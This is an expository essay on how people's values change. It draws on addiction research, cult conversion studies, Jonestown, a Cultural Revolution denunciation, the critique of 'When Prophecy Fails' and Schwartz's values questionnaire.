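Some rats keep taking a drug when most would stop. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza reported on rats that had taken cocaine for about three months. About 17 per cent met the criteria for all three behaviours they tested: seeking cocaine when it was unavailable, working unusually hard for it, and continuing to take it when it came with an electric shock. A rat met each criterion by scoring in roughly the top third, so only about 4 per cent would have met all three if the behaviours were unrelated.

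In experiments that offer an alternative, a minority of similar size still chooses the drug. Cantin and colleagues pooled five years of their own data and found that fewer than 15 per cent of the rats with the heaviest past use still preferred cocaine. These rats chose it even when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar. Neuroscience News' *Mechanisms Behind Choosing Alcohol Over Healthy Rewards Identified* (2018) describes an experiment in which about 15 per cent of rats chose alcohol over a sweet drink. These rats had less of a molecule that clears an inhibitory chemical from the amygdala, and reducing this molecule in other rats made them switch to alcohol.

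Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla (2019), in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, explain that researchers rank animals in this way to reflect that some people are more vulnerable than others. But a rat that accepts shocks for a drug may still respond to other rewards. In Venniro's work, companions were as effective an alternative reward for rats with high addiction scores as for the rest.

### Soldiers who came home

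Heroin was cheap in Vietnam in 1971, and so pure that most American soldiers who used it could smoke it. The sociologist Lee Robins studied enlisted men who returned to the United States that September. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had been addicted.

Only about 5 per cent of the men who had been addicted became addicted again in their first ten months at home, and about 12 per cent did within three years. Few of them had treatment. At the time, most heroin addicts who left American hospitals relapsed within months.

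About half of the previously addicted men used heroin again at home, and most of those did not return to addiction, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why most stayed free of addiction. They had also left behind the war, the boredom, the friends they used heroin with and the places that reminded them of it. The army had given them a strong reason to stop, since a man who failed a urine test before departure had to stay in Vietnam for treatment. About one in ten failed, roughly half the proportion who had been addicted.

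This quick recovery fits the cost claim, which predicts that people return to their old values when the pressure lifts. But Robins measured drug use and addiction, not what the men valued, so a soldier who smoked heroin to get through the war might have wanted the same things throughout.

### How many people recover

In surveys of the general population, too, most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used interviews with about 43,000 American adults to estimate how long dependence lasts.

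| Drug | Years until half have recovered | Recover at some point in life (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 26 | 84 |
| Alcohol | 14 | 91 |
| Cannabis | 6 | 97 |
| Cocaine | 5 | 99 |

People counted as recovered if they no longer met the criteria for dependence, so some still used the drug. The lifetime figures are projections that assume people who are dependent now will recover at the same rate as people did in the past.

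Critics object that such surveys miss the most severely ill, who may be homeless, in prison or dead. A study of 581 men whom California sent to compulsory treatment for heroin addiction in the early 1960s shows how much this can matter. When Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues traced the men 33 years later, 284 had died. The researchers interviewed 242 of the survivors, and about one in five tested positive for heroin. A household survey would have missed the dead, who were nearly half of the original group, and could have counted many of the survivors as successes.

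Clinics give a misleading picture in the other direction. Suppose that every year 90 people in a town develop an addiction that lasts two years, and 10 develop one that lasts 30 years. At any time the town has 180 people with the short kind and 300 with the long kind. A doctor who treats a representative sample of them will think that addiction usually lasts decades, although nine in ten people who develop it recover within two years.

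Cocaine users recover much sooner than smokers, which is surprising if the strength of a drug's effect on dopamine determines how long people stay addicted. The psychologist Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), argues that people often stop when drug use conflicts with their work, their families or their finances. Cigarettes are legal, and smokers can hold jobs and raise children for years before becoming ill, so they have less reason to stop on any particular day. If Heyman is right, people's other values help them stop, and they stop sooner when the drug threatens those values sooner. But cocaine is also harder to obtain, which alone could shorten the addiction.

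### Paying people to abstain

Evidence that drug users can respond to other rewards comes from *contingency management*, in which patients earn cash, vouchers or prizes when tests show that they have not used a drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested the treatment in 1994 with 40 people dependent on cocaine, all of whom received counselling. Those who could also earn vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40 per cent of the rest.

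The vouchers were worth at most about $1,000 in total, a small sum compared with what many of the patients had lost to cocaine. But they came quickly and reliably, whereas the benefits of quitting, such as a repaired marriage, can take years and may never arrive. Venniro's rats were also less willing to give up drugs for company when the company was delayed.

In larger trials, most people still don't abstain for long. In 2005 Nancy Petry and colleagues reported on 415 users of cocaine and other stimulants at community clinics. About 19 per cent of those who could win prizes abstained for the full 12 weeks, compared with about 5 per cent of those who received only usual care.

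Whether people stay abstinent after the payments end is more relevant to their values. Some evidence suggests that the effects of payment shrink but do not disappear, although Shirazi, Carley and colleagues (2025) say in *What does a dollar mean to you* that they do not last. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered employees of a large American company up to $750 to stop smoking. Nine or 12 months after enrolling, 14.7 per cent had stopped, compared with 5 per cent of employees who received only information. Six months later, when they could earn no more payments, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials of treatment for illegal drug use and found that the odds of abstinence were still about 22 per cent higher in the paid groups, typically half a year after treatment.

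Shirazi and colleagues propose linking payments to what a patient already cares about. For example, someone who wants to recover for the sake of his grandchildren could earn tickets to take them to the zoo. They have not yet tested whether this works better than cash. If it did, that would suggest the patient had still cared about his grandchildren during the addiction and only needed a more immediate reason to act on it.

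When addicts stop using drugs in exchange for cash, the result is harder to interpret. An addict who hates his addiction may take the money because it helps him do what he already wanted. Someone who thinks heroin is the best thing in his life may also stop for twelve weeks if the money is good enough, just as a man who loves his job might take a well-paid break from it.

### Parents who use drugs

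Having a child gives many people a reason to stop. Pereira and Morrell cite evidence that wanting to care for a child reduces drug use in new mothers, and that treatment is generally more effective when it supports the bond between mother and infant.

Ariadna Forray and colleagues (2015) followed women in a treatment trial who had been using drugs, alcohol or cigarettes before or during early pregnancy. During pregnancy, 73 per cent of the cocaine users stopped, as did 96 per cent of the heavy drinkers but only 32 per cent of the smokers. After giving birth, 80 per cent of the women who had been abstinent in the last month of pregnancy returned to at least one substance, counting cigarettes. These women had agreed to join a trial, so they may have been more determined to stop than other pregnant users.

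Rats show a different pattern. *Brain Reward Pathway Dysfunction in Maternal Depression and Addiction* reports that rats that had learned to take cocaine before pregnancy took more while pregnant and less after giving birth. It notes that this is hard to reconcile with reports that drug use disorders impair human mothers' care. In the United States, officials record a parent's drug use as a factor in about a third of foster care placements.

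We can't infer from that figure how often drugs overcome parental love. Officials are more likely to investigate poor families, and a parent who can't pay for childcare or a lawyer is more likely to lose a child than a wealthy parent who uses the same drug. Fear of losing their children can also keep mothers from asking for treatment. A mother who is intoxicated or in withdrawal may respond slowly to her baby while caring about him as much as ever.

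Many parents with addictions suffered serious harm long before they took drugs. Shanta Dube and colleagues (2003) surveyed more than 8,000 American adults about childhood abuse, neglect and trouble at home. People who reported five or more kinds of these experiences were seven to ten times as likely to report problems with illegal drugs as people who reported none. The survey relied on people's memories, and parents may pass on a genetic risk of addiction as well as creating a troubled home.

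Experiments on monkeys suggest that social experience affects cocaine use. According to Nader, adolescent monkeys whose mothers had maltreated them in infancy took up cocaine faster than other monkeys, although they did not go on to increase their intake more. In another study, researchers stressed monkeys by putting each one in a protected space inside the pen of four strangers. Afterward, low-ranking monkeys found cocaine more rewarding, while dominant monkeys found it less so. If poverty and fear have similar effects on people, a parent's drug use may reflect what she has lived through more than a change in how much she values her child.

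### Whether the person's values have changed

In 1971, Frankfurt described three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants not to want his drug, and he struggles against the craving but loses. The wanton has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. All three might take the same dose, so we can't tell from their conduct which of them endorses the drug.

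Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. He proposed that valuing something means judging it to be worthwhile, which is different from wanting it, however strongly. His example was a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. On Watson's view, an addict can likewise crave heroin intensely without valuing it at all.

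Both philosophers allow for an addict who uses a drug while judging that he shouldn't. Neil Levy argues in *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) that the addict's judgement often shifts instead. When he takes the drug, he thinks that taking it is the best thing to do, all things considered, though he thinks the opposite before and afterwards. According to Levy, he has lost the ability to make his decisions hold over time.

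The psychiatrist George Ainslie showed how such a reversal can happen without any new information. He proposed that people discount future rewards steeply when the wait is short. A simple version of his formula is:

present value = size of the reward ÷ (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a man rates a dose of heroin at 6 and a sober day with his daughter two days later at 10, and he can have only one of them. A week before the dose, the heroin is worth 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the day with his daughter is worth 10 ÷ 10, or 1, so he plans to stay sober. When the heroin is in front of him, it is worth 6 and the day is worth 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. He takes the heroin, although his ratings of 6 and 10 have not changed.

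A trial in Russia shows how much the timing of a decision to abstain can matter. Evgeny Krupitsky and colleagues (2012) gave 306 people with heroin addiction either naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, or a placebo. Some received naltrexone as an implant that lasted about two months, and others as a daily pill. After six months, 53 per cent of the implant group were still in treatment and had not relapsed, compared with 16 per cent of those given the pill and 11 per cent of those given only placebos. Patients with the implant had to choose abstinence only once every two months instead of every day. But the implant also blocked heroin's effects in patients who changed their minds, so the trial doesn't show how often that happened.

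A judgement that lasts an hour does not count as value drift here. But if the man makes it every day for ten years, it becomes hard to say which judgement represents his real values. He is sincere both when he decides that one more dose is worth it and when he regrets it an hour later. Choosing the calmer judgement seems reasonable, because he makes it when he can consider his whole life. He might object that when he is calm he forgets how bad his life feels without the drug.

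The philosopher Hanna Pickard (2026) takes this objection seriously. The title of her book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, refers to the isolated rats of the standard experiments. She asks why people keep using drugs when it severely harms them, and she thinks that different people have different reasons. In earlier work, she argued that many use drugs to relieve psychological pain and have few other ways to relieve it. A lonely man who drinks because nothing else eases his grief may value exactly what he valued before he started drinking, but he has fewer ways to get it.

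Pickard's answer also involves identity. For some people, being an addict determines how they spend their days and who their friends are, and they may struggle to imagine who they would be without drugs. She draws on the theory that people who value belonging to a group try to live up to its norms, which for an addict include using drugs self-destructively. Such a person may have come to value something new, but the change would come more from loyalty and belonging, as it does in a regiment or congregation, than from the drug's effect on the reward signal.

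Pickard's evidence comes mainly from people who quit. The psychologist Robert West asked a group of long-term smokers who had quit that week how they saw themselves, and half said they were ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those ex-smokers were still abstinent, while everyone who had identified as a smoker was smoking again. Pickard suggests that calling oneself an ex-smoker helps to make it true, though she describes West's study as informal. Another explanation is that the people who still saw themselves as smokers had stronger cravings and were realistic about their chances. Larger studies have also linked not seeing oneself as an addict with staying abstinent, but the same explanation could apply to them.

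Frankfurt's example of the willing addict suggests a better way to tell whether a person's values have changed or he is failing to act on them. Researchers could offer addicts a safe treatment that permanently removed their craving. An unwilling addict would accept, while a willing addict would refuse, or would want his craving back if it went away. Someone might also refuse because he feared losing his friends or his only relief from pain, so the offer would have to include help with those problems.

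Levy's addict might accept on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, so the researchers would need to ask the person while he was craving the drug, just after he had taken it, and after several months without it. If he refused every time, and said he would be happy for his children to live as he did, he would probably have come to endorse the drug. To call this value drift, we would need to know what he valued before he first used it. A man who cared little about work or family at 16 has not changed his values if he puts heroin ahead of both at 30.

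## How cults and political campaigns replace family ties

People who join a cult usually make friends there before they accept its doctrine. These friendships give them a reason to take the doctrine seriously, and the doctrine may later give them a reason to leave their families. In the terms used earlier, the group redirects their attachment. The word "cult" covers very different groups, so what is true of one may not be true of another. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements* that the press began lumping them together after the deaths at Jonestown in 1978.

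### Friends before beliefs

In the early 1960s the sociologist John Lofland observed a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), but the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* identifies it as the beginnings of the Unification Church. Its members later became known as "Moonies", after their Korean leader, Sun Myung Moon.

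By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark proposed that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a full convert:

- long-lasting and acutely felt tension in their life
- a habit of looking for religious solutions to problems
- a view of themselves as a religious seeker
- a turning point, such as failing an exam or moving to a new town
- an emotional bond with one or more members
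- few or weak ties to people outside who might object
- daily contact with committed members

Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 people, and all 15 fitted their model. This is weaker support than it seems, because they built the model from the same people. Tension and turning points are also common among young adults, most of whom never join a cult.

The details about friendship are more convincing. The missionary who brought the doctrine to America, called Miss Lee in the study, had lived in the leader's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, even though she "could not agree with the message intellectually" at the time. Lester, a graduate student, turned his life over to Miss Lee and weeks later was still trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect. The other early converts were three neighboring housewives, one of their husbands, and his coworker. Lofland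 and Stark concluded that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

Most converts had nobody outside the group close enough to notice what was happening, but one newly married student did. As he grew attached to Lester and Miss Lee, his wife tried to accept their beliefs but seemed embarrassed at the meetings. One night he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing altogether only months later. Behavior and belief usually change together, but in this one case the student's attachment to his wife determined what he did before his beliefs changed.

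Family ties did not always keep converts at home. Two of the first female converts deserted their husbands and children, causing such an outcry that the group moved to another city. Some early converts were already unhappy in their marriages, which may help explain why a woman would leave her husband, but not why she would leave her children.

Later researchers kept only part of the model. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, compared ten case studies of different groups. They rejected several of the conditions, found that others applied only to some types of group, and singled out bonds and intensive contact with members. Breschel notes that Lofland never meant the model to apply widely.

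### Warmth, separation and the cost of leaving

The new bond often begins with a lot of attention. Galanter (1989), in *Cults and New Religious Movements*, describes members showering potential converts with affection, which relieves people who are lonely or think little of themselves. According to a 1984 *Spectator* review of Barker's book on the Unification Church, members never left a guest alone. In Liverpool they told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco they gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

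The next step is to spend more time with members and less with everyone else. The group Lofland and Stark studied put most effort into persuading sympathizers to move into its shared houses. One woman resisted for about 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later went to Germany as a missionary. When someone in a shared house began to doubt, other members were there to explain the doubt as an attack by Satan.

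Families who object can make the separation worse. A newly converted soldier wrote to his mother about the group, and she called him a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, but decided that he now understood a little of the rejection Jesus had suffered. Her disapproval might otherwise have made him reconsider, but Miss Lee had taught her followers that the road would get harder as they came closer to God, so he expected disapproval if the group was right. Himmler similarly taught his men to expect revulsion.

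Leaving also becomes harder, even if the group becomes no more attractive. Suppose a woman rates her ordinary life at 5 and life in the group at 7, so she moves in. A year later the excitement has gone and she rates the group at 4. But she has given up her job, quarrelled with her parents and lost touch with her friends, so she now rates life outside at 2. She stays, although she is less happy than she was before she joined.

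For *The "Moonies"* (1979), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter and his colleagues had a representative sample of 237 Unification Church members complete a 216-item questionnaire. The members reported significantly more distress before conversion than after it. But they still scored below a comparison group of the same age and sex on general well-being, so they seem to have been relieved without being especially happy.

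Conversion may not account for all of this relief. Lofland and Stark observed that converts typically describe their lives as terrible before and wonderful now, and the members in Galanter's survey were judging their past from inside the group. People also tend to join when things are going badly. Someone who has just failed his exams and left home will probably feel better a year later even if he doesn't join.

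Galanter later followed 305 engaged members whose leader had chosen their partners. *"Moonies" get married* reports that three years later, 95 per cent were still active in the church and 85 per cent had married the assigned partner. Members who did not meet the church's expectations were more distressed than the rest, while close ties to the church seemed to offset the strain of such an unusual marriage. This fits the idea that members come to depend on the group's approval, but unhappy members may also have been more likely to break the rules.

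Galanter's results depend on who answered. Langone points out in *Research on Destructive Cults* that Galanter had almost complete cooperation in most of his studies of the church, including 100 per cent at a meeting the church organized. Other researchers posted 100 questionnaires to current cult members and got no replies. Members who fill in a form at a church event may hesitate to admit that they are miserable.

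### How many people join, and how many stay

Barker, who taught at the London School of Economics, found that about 90 per cent of the roughly 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's workshops in 1979 did not join. About 4 per cent of attendees were full-time members two years later.

| People studied | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a workshop | About 1,000 | About 4 per cent were full-time members two years later |
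| Engaged, long-standing members | 305 | 95 per cent were still active three years later |
| People who had left | 66 | 23 reported serious emotional problems after leaving |

The engaged members had already stayed for a long time, and most people who found the life unbearable had left before Galanter arrived. Barker's visitors are a better guide to what happens to newcomers, though they were not typical of the public either, since they had agreed to spend a weekend with the church.

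Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain why people joined. But many psychologists and psychiatrists at the time described members as helpless victims of *brainwashing*, and some parents hired "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. In a survey of Washington residents in January 1979, almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families. The researchers also asked about a cult they had invented, and more than a quarter of respondents disapproved of it.

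Barker objected that supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed. Former members who left on their own were considerably less hostile. Galanter found the same difference among the 66 former members in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*. Most still felt some loyalty to the church and its beliefs nearly four years after leaving, but those who had been deprogrammed were more negative and had coerced others to leave. Deprogrammers may therefore influence how former members describe having been controlled.

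Barker (2011) recalls that a church member, worried that another sociologist was relying on a disaffected former member and the media, asked whether she would like to study the movement. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists her questionnaires not only from 224 British members but also from 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

Her figures refute the claim that the church's methods were irresistible, but they don't show that those who stayed had chosen freely. Most people who try heroin don't become addicted either, and that doesn't prove that addicts are in full control. The church's opponents also argued that recruiting 4 per cent of people from one weekend was remarkable, given that these recruits gave up their jobs and homes.

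Supporters of the brainwashing theory usually cited the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, whose book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* appeared in 1961. In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through Communist "thought reform" in China. Many of the Westerners had been in prison, where interrogators kept them awake and in chains, and cellmates shouted at them for hours until they confessed. They were then suddenly treated kindly, as long as they kept confessing and studied the correct doctrine. Lifton described eight features of such settings, including control of all communication, a demand for purity, a cult of confession, and a doctrine that overrides the person's own experience.

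Even this treatment did not reliably change what people valued. After their release, most of the Westerners gave up the views they had professed in prison, though some were confused for months and a few went on defending their captors. American prisoners of war in Korea also went through Communist indoctrination, but more than 3,500 of them returned home and 21 refused.

Friendship seems to have mattered in the prisons too. Lofland and Stark quote the psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the same Chinese methods and thought that identifying with a "more reformed cellmate" influenced a prisoner most. A guard could force a man to recite the doctrine, but a cellmate he liked and depended on might persuade him that it was true. Friends among the believers also influenced recruits to the Unification Church, who could usually leave.

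### Consent, deception and force at Jonestown

Jim Jones, an American preacher, led about 1,000 members of his Peoples Temple to Jonestown, a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Members called him "Dad", most children slept in dormitories away from their parents, and people reported their own relatives for disloyalty. Residents could not easily leave, because the Temple held their passports and the capital was some 150 miles away.

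In November 1978 Leo Ryan, a member of the US Congress, came to investigate. About 15 residents asked to leave with him, several of them in family groups. On 18 November, Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. Jones then gathered the residents and told them to die. Staff used syringes to squirt cyanide into the babies' mouths. The older children were poisoned next, and the adults drank the cyanide from cups. More than 900 people died. According to Barker, nearly 300 of them were under 17 and another 200 were over 65.

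The children did not consent. Some parents carried their children forward or gave them the poison themselves. A tape recording of the meeting helps explain how this could happen. Jones said soldiers would parachute in and torture the children because of Ryan's death. He also said, falsely, that the poison caused no convulsions. A mother who believed him could have thought she was sparing her child something worse. Her love for the child would then have given her a reason to kill, just as fear for their families may have given some of the killers in Rwanda a reason.

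Some adults seem to have consented. On the tape, several thank Jones and urge the others to be calm. Christine Miller argues with him that the babies deserve to live, and people in the crowd shout her down. The community had also rehearsed on at least one earlier night, when Jones told residents that they were drinking poison and revealed only afterwards that it was a test of loyalty. Some of those who lined up first in November may have expected another test, but nobody could have thought so once the children began to die.

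Armed guards stood around the pavilion, and survivors said that some people were held down and injected, though nobody knows how many. A Guyanese pathologist reported needle marks on many of the adults he examined, but American pathologists performed only seven autopsies, weeks later. Barker wrote that several people were shot as they tried to escape, but the only two people in the settlement known to have died of gunshot wounds were Jones and one of his nurses. The children died first, which also put pressure on the parents, because a father who had just watched his children die had much less reason to run.

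Eleven people had slipped away that morning and walked out through the jungle, including a young mother with her three-year-old son tied to her back. Her attachment to her son gave her a reason to escape. The parents who stayed may have loved their children as much as she did, but they believed Jones, or saw no way out.

### A son who reported his mother

The Chinese government went further than Jones in one respect, because it asked children all over the country to be more loyal to Mao Zedong than to their parents. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to purge China of his opponents and old ideas. Students formed groups of Red Guards, who humiliated and beat teachers, officials and sometimes their own relatives. A popular song told them that father and mother were dear, but not as dear as Chairman Mao.

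Zhang Hongbing, a schoolboy in Anhui province in eastern China, had changed his first name to one that means "red soldier". When his father, a local health official, became a target of the campaign, Zhang wrote a poster denouncing him. One evening in February 1970, when Zhang was 16, his mother, Fang Zhongmou, criticized Mao's personality cult at home and defended Liu Shaoqi, the head of state whom Mao had purged. Zhang and his father threatened to report her, but she would not take it back.

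Zhang's father went out to inform the authorities. Zhang was afraid his father might not go through with it, so he wrote his own denunciation calling for his mother to be shot and left it at the home of an army representative. Soldiers and officials took her away that night, and two months later she was executed.

Zhang told his story to Chinese and foreign journalists in 2013. He said that as his mother spoke, she stopped seeming like his mother and became a class enemy, even a monster. If he remembered correctly, he lost his affection for her within minutes, too quickly for gradual learning to explain. Years of school lessons and rallies had probably already taught him how to regard anyone who spoke against Mao, and his mother's words put her in that category.

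He also had reasons to be afraid. Children of disgraced parents had to "draw a clear line" between themselves and their families, or they could lose their schooling and prospects. Keeping silent about a counter-revolutionary was dangerous too. But he did more than protect himself, since his father was already on his way to report her and nobody required the son to ask for her death. By the tests used earlier, this is fairly strong evidence that he endorsed what he did.

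A court cleared his mother's name in 1980, and Zhang later became a lawyer. He has campaigned to have her grave protected as a historical site, and says he wants people to treat him as an example of what not to do. He has described dreams in which he kneels and begs her forgiveness, and she never answers. The Communist Party had condemned the Cultural Revolution long before he spoke, so he may have taken on the values of a later time, like the German policemen questioned in the 1960s. But the party did not encourage people to dwell on such stories, and his remorse brought him public disgrace.

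Zhang's case shows that a political campaign can turn a son against his mother. No one knows how often this happened, because children who heard a parent complain about Mao and kept quiet left no record.

### A famous study of failed prophecy

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was for decades the best-known evidence that members stay loyal to a group even when events prove their leader wrong. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who claimed to receive messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

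No saucers came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers, who had previously avoided attention, now believed more firmly and began trying to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which Browning later applied to policemen who learned to justify their killings.

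*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' own notes, once sealed in Festinger's papers, to show that much of this was wrong. The group had recruited well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife, Lillian, were Martin's most important followers. He had published the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September 1954, although *When Prophecy Fails* states that no recipient of his announcement had published it. The notes also describe a "vigorous attempt to sell" some teenage boys on the idea that they were among the chosen.

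The researchers also helped produce the events they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he himself had given up almost everything for the cause and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and said that all his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, began writing, and produced the message about the light. Riecken later wrote that he had "precipitated" the scene.

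Liz Williams, an observer, invented a mystical dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from space. She also looked after the Laugheads' children in Michigan. Charles Laughead's sister asked a psychologist to check on the children. When the psychologist came, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told her to stop investigating. Officials at the psychologist's university then told her to drop the case.

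The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and the 24 volumes her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, but they do not seem to have promoted the prophecy again.

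Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, which may be too strong. Someone who says she never expected a physical rescue could be reinterpreting her prediction to avoid admitting that it failed, which is close to what Festinger's theory would predict. Kelly also says that Festinger and his coauthors knew their central claims were false, but the notes are better evidence of their interference than of what they believed.

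Other groups have rarely behaved as the book described. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 on Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The Pentecostals kept their faith but did not try to convert outsiders. Kelly also cites studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions reduced enthusiasm or recruitment.

In the review *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. Scholars had believed the opposite partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study. Kelly says that of five groups an influential survey presented as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do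 better than those that depend on a leader's private revelations, because members can decide that someone misread the text and still believe in it.

Defenders of dissonance theory reply that it never depended on Martin's followers. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, cites thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who thought the article was genuine afterwards believed more strongly that he was. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* adds that Festinger set out five conditions for such a reaction, and that the theory does not predict that it always happens or lasts forever.

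The experimental evidence also has problems. In 2024 a large group of laboratories asked students to write essays that contradicted their opinions, and the students' opinions moved towards what they had written. The theory implies that opinions should move further when students have more choice about writing the essay, but they did not. Defenders of the theory answer that even the students with little choice felt fairly free. Browning's account of the policemen therefore remains plausible, but *When Prophecy Fails* no longer gives it much support.

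The historian Aaron Gulyas also objected, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly had concentrated too much on recruitment and too little on how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies in his paper that this wider belief doesn't count, because all three already held it before the prophecy and the prophecy's failure didn't disprove it. He is right about what the book claimed, but the wider commitment matters more than the failed prophecy for understanding what happens to a person's values. Charles Laughead had lost his job, and a court had taken custody of his youngest daughter while he faced accusations of insanity. He and Lillian later joined Martin in Latin America, where they studied messages from space together.

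## What conversion and leaving a faith change in measured values

Charles and Lillian Laughead stopped promoting a failed prophecy but kept the outlook that had made it believable, whereas a religious convert seems to replace the outlook itself. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the American psychologist William James (1902) described conversion as a change in a person's central concerns. Each aim, he wrote, comes with its own kind of excitement and its own set of ideas. When a president goes camping with a gun and a fishing rod, he forgets his official worries and behaves like a different man. If he never went back to politics, the change would for practical purposes be permanent. James called the ideas from which a person usually acts "the habitual centre of his personal energy". In a conversion, religious ideas once on the edge of a person's mind move to this centre and stay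 there.

On this account, a person can convert without acquiring new values. He may always have thought that people should help the poor, the way many people think they should exercise, and only now begin to organize his life around helping them.

James thought emotional excitement brings such changes about. If he was right, feeling can move people's values as well as keep them in place. He admitted that nobody could explain why an idea suddenly excites someone after leaving them indifferent for years. He compared the mind to a building that slowly weakens but stands until a shock brings it down. The French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy, whom James quotes, stopped being a Christian despite "sacred affections" that made the thought dreadful to him and helped keep him from admitting it until long afterward.

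James also reported figures that his colleague Edwin Starbuck had collected from 100 converts. In this group, 93 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the men said they had backslid in some way. But only six people had changed their faith, and most of the others had become less enthusiastic. Starbuck concluded that converts keep identifying with the religious life even when their feelings for it fade. This would count against the fixing claim, but all 100 were members of evangelical churches, so converts who had lost their faith and left would mostly have been missing.

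### Why converts exaggerate the break

Lofland and Stark observed that converts typically describe their earlier lives as terrible. The sociologist David Snow spent a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) report that one couple in the movement had thought they were happily married, and realized only after converting that there were "many barriers" between them. Snow and Machalek call this *biographical reconstruction*. Converts drop some parts of their past and reinterpret others to fit what they now believe.

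Jonathan Edwards, whose sermons on hell Bennett discussed, noticed the same thing in the eighteenth century. James quotes his remark that a convert's experience at first seems "like a confused chaos". The convert then picks out the parts that resemble the steps his church expects, talks about them until they stand out, and gradually forgets the rest.

McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, adds that any story needs a problem for its ending to solve, so someone explaining how he found God has to begin with what was wrong beforehand. Lofland and Stark made long-lasting tension a condition of conversion because converts reported it, but McKinnon thinks they may have mistaken the structure of a story for the stages of a process. Former members' accounts raise the same difficulty. A man who converts and later leaves will tell a different story about the same years, and McKinnon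 sees no reason to assume the second version is truer.

This makes the older research hard to interpret. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed it in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that conversion barely affects basic traits, such as how outgoing or conscientious someone is, but can profoundly change a person's goals, attitudes, identity and sense of what life is for. The pattern seemed to be the same for sudden and gradual conversions, and for old and new religions. But they warned that most of the studies had questioned people only once or asked them to remember what they used to be like.

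### Measuring what people put first

To avoid relying on memory, researchers have to measure people's values before anyone knows who will convert. Most use a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, whose definition of values came up earlier. In one version, people rate a list of values on a nine-point scale, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". Their answers give scores for ten basic values:

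| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism |

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who cares a lot about tradition usually cares less about stimulation. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their scores to find out what matters most to them. The scores are a better guide than conduct to the values people endorse, though people may give the answers they think a good person would give.

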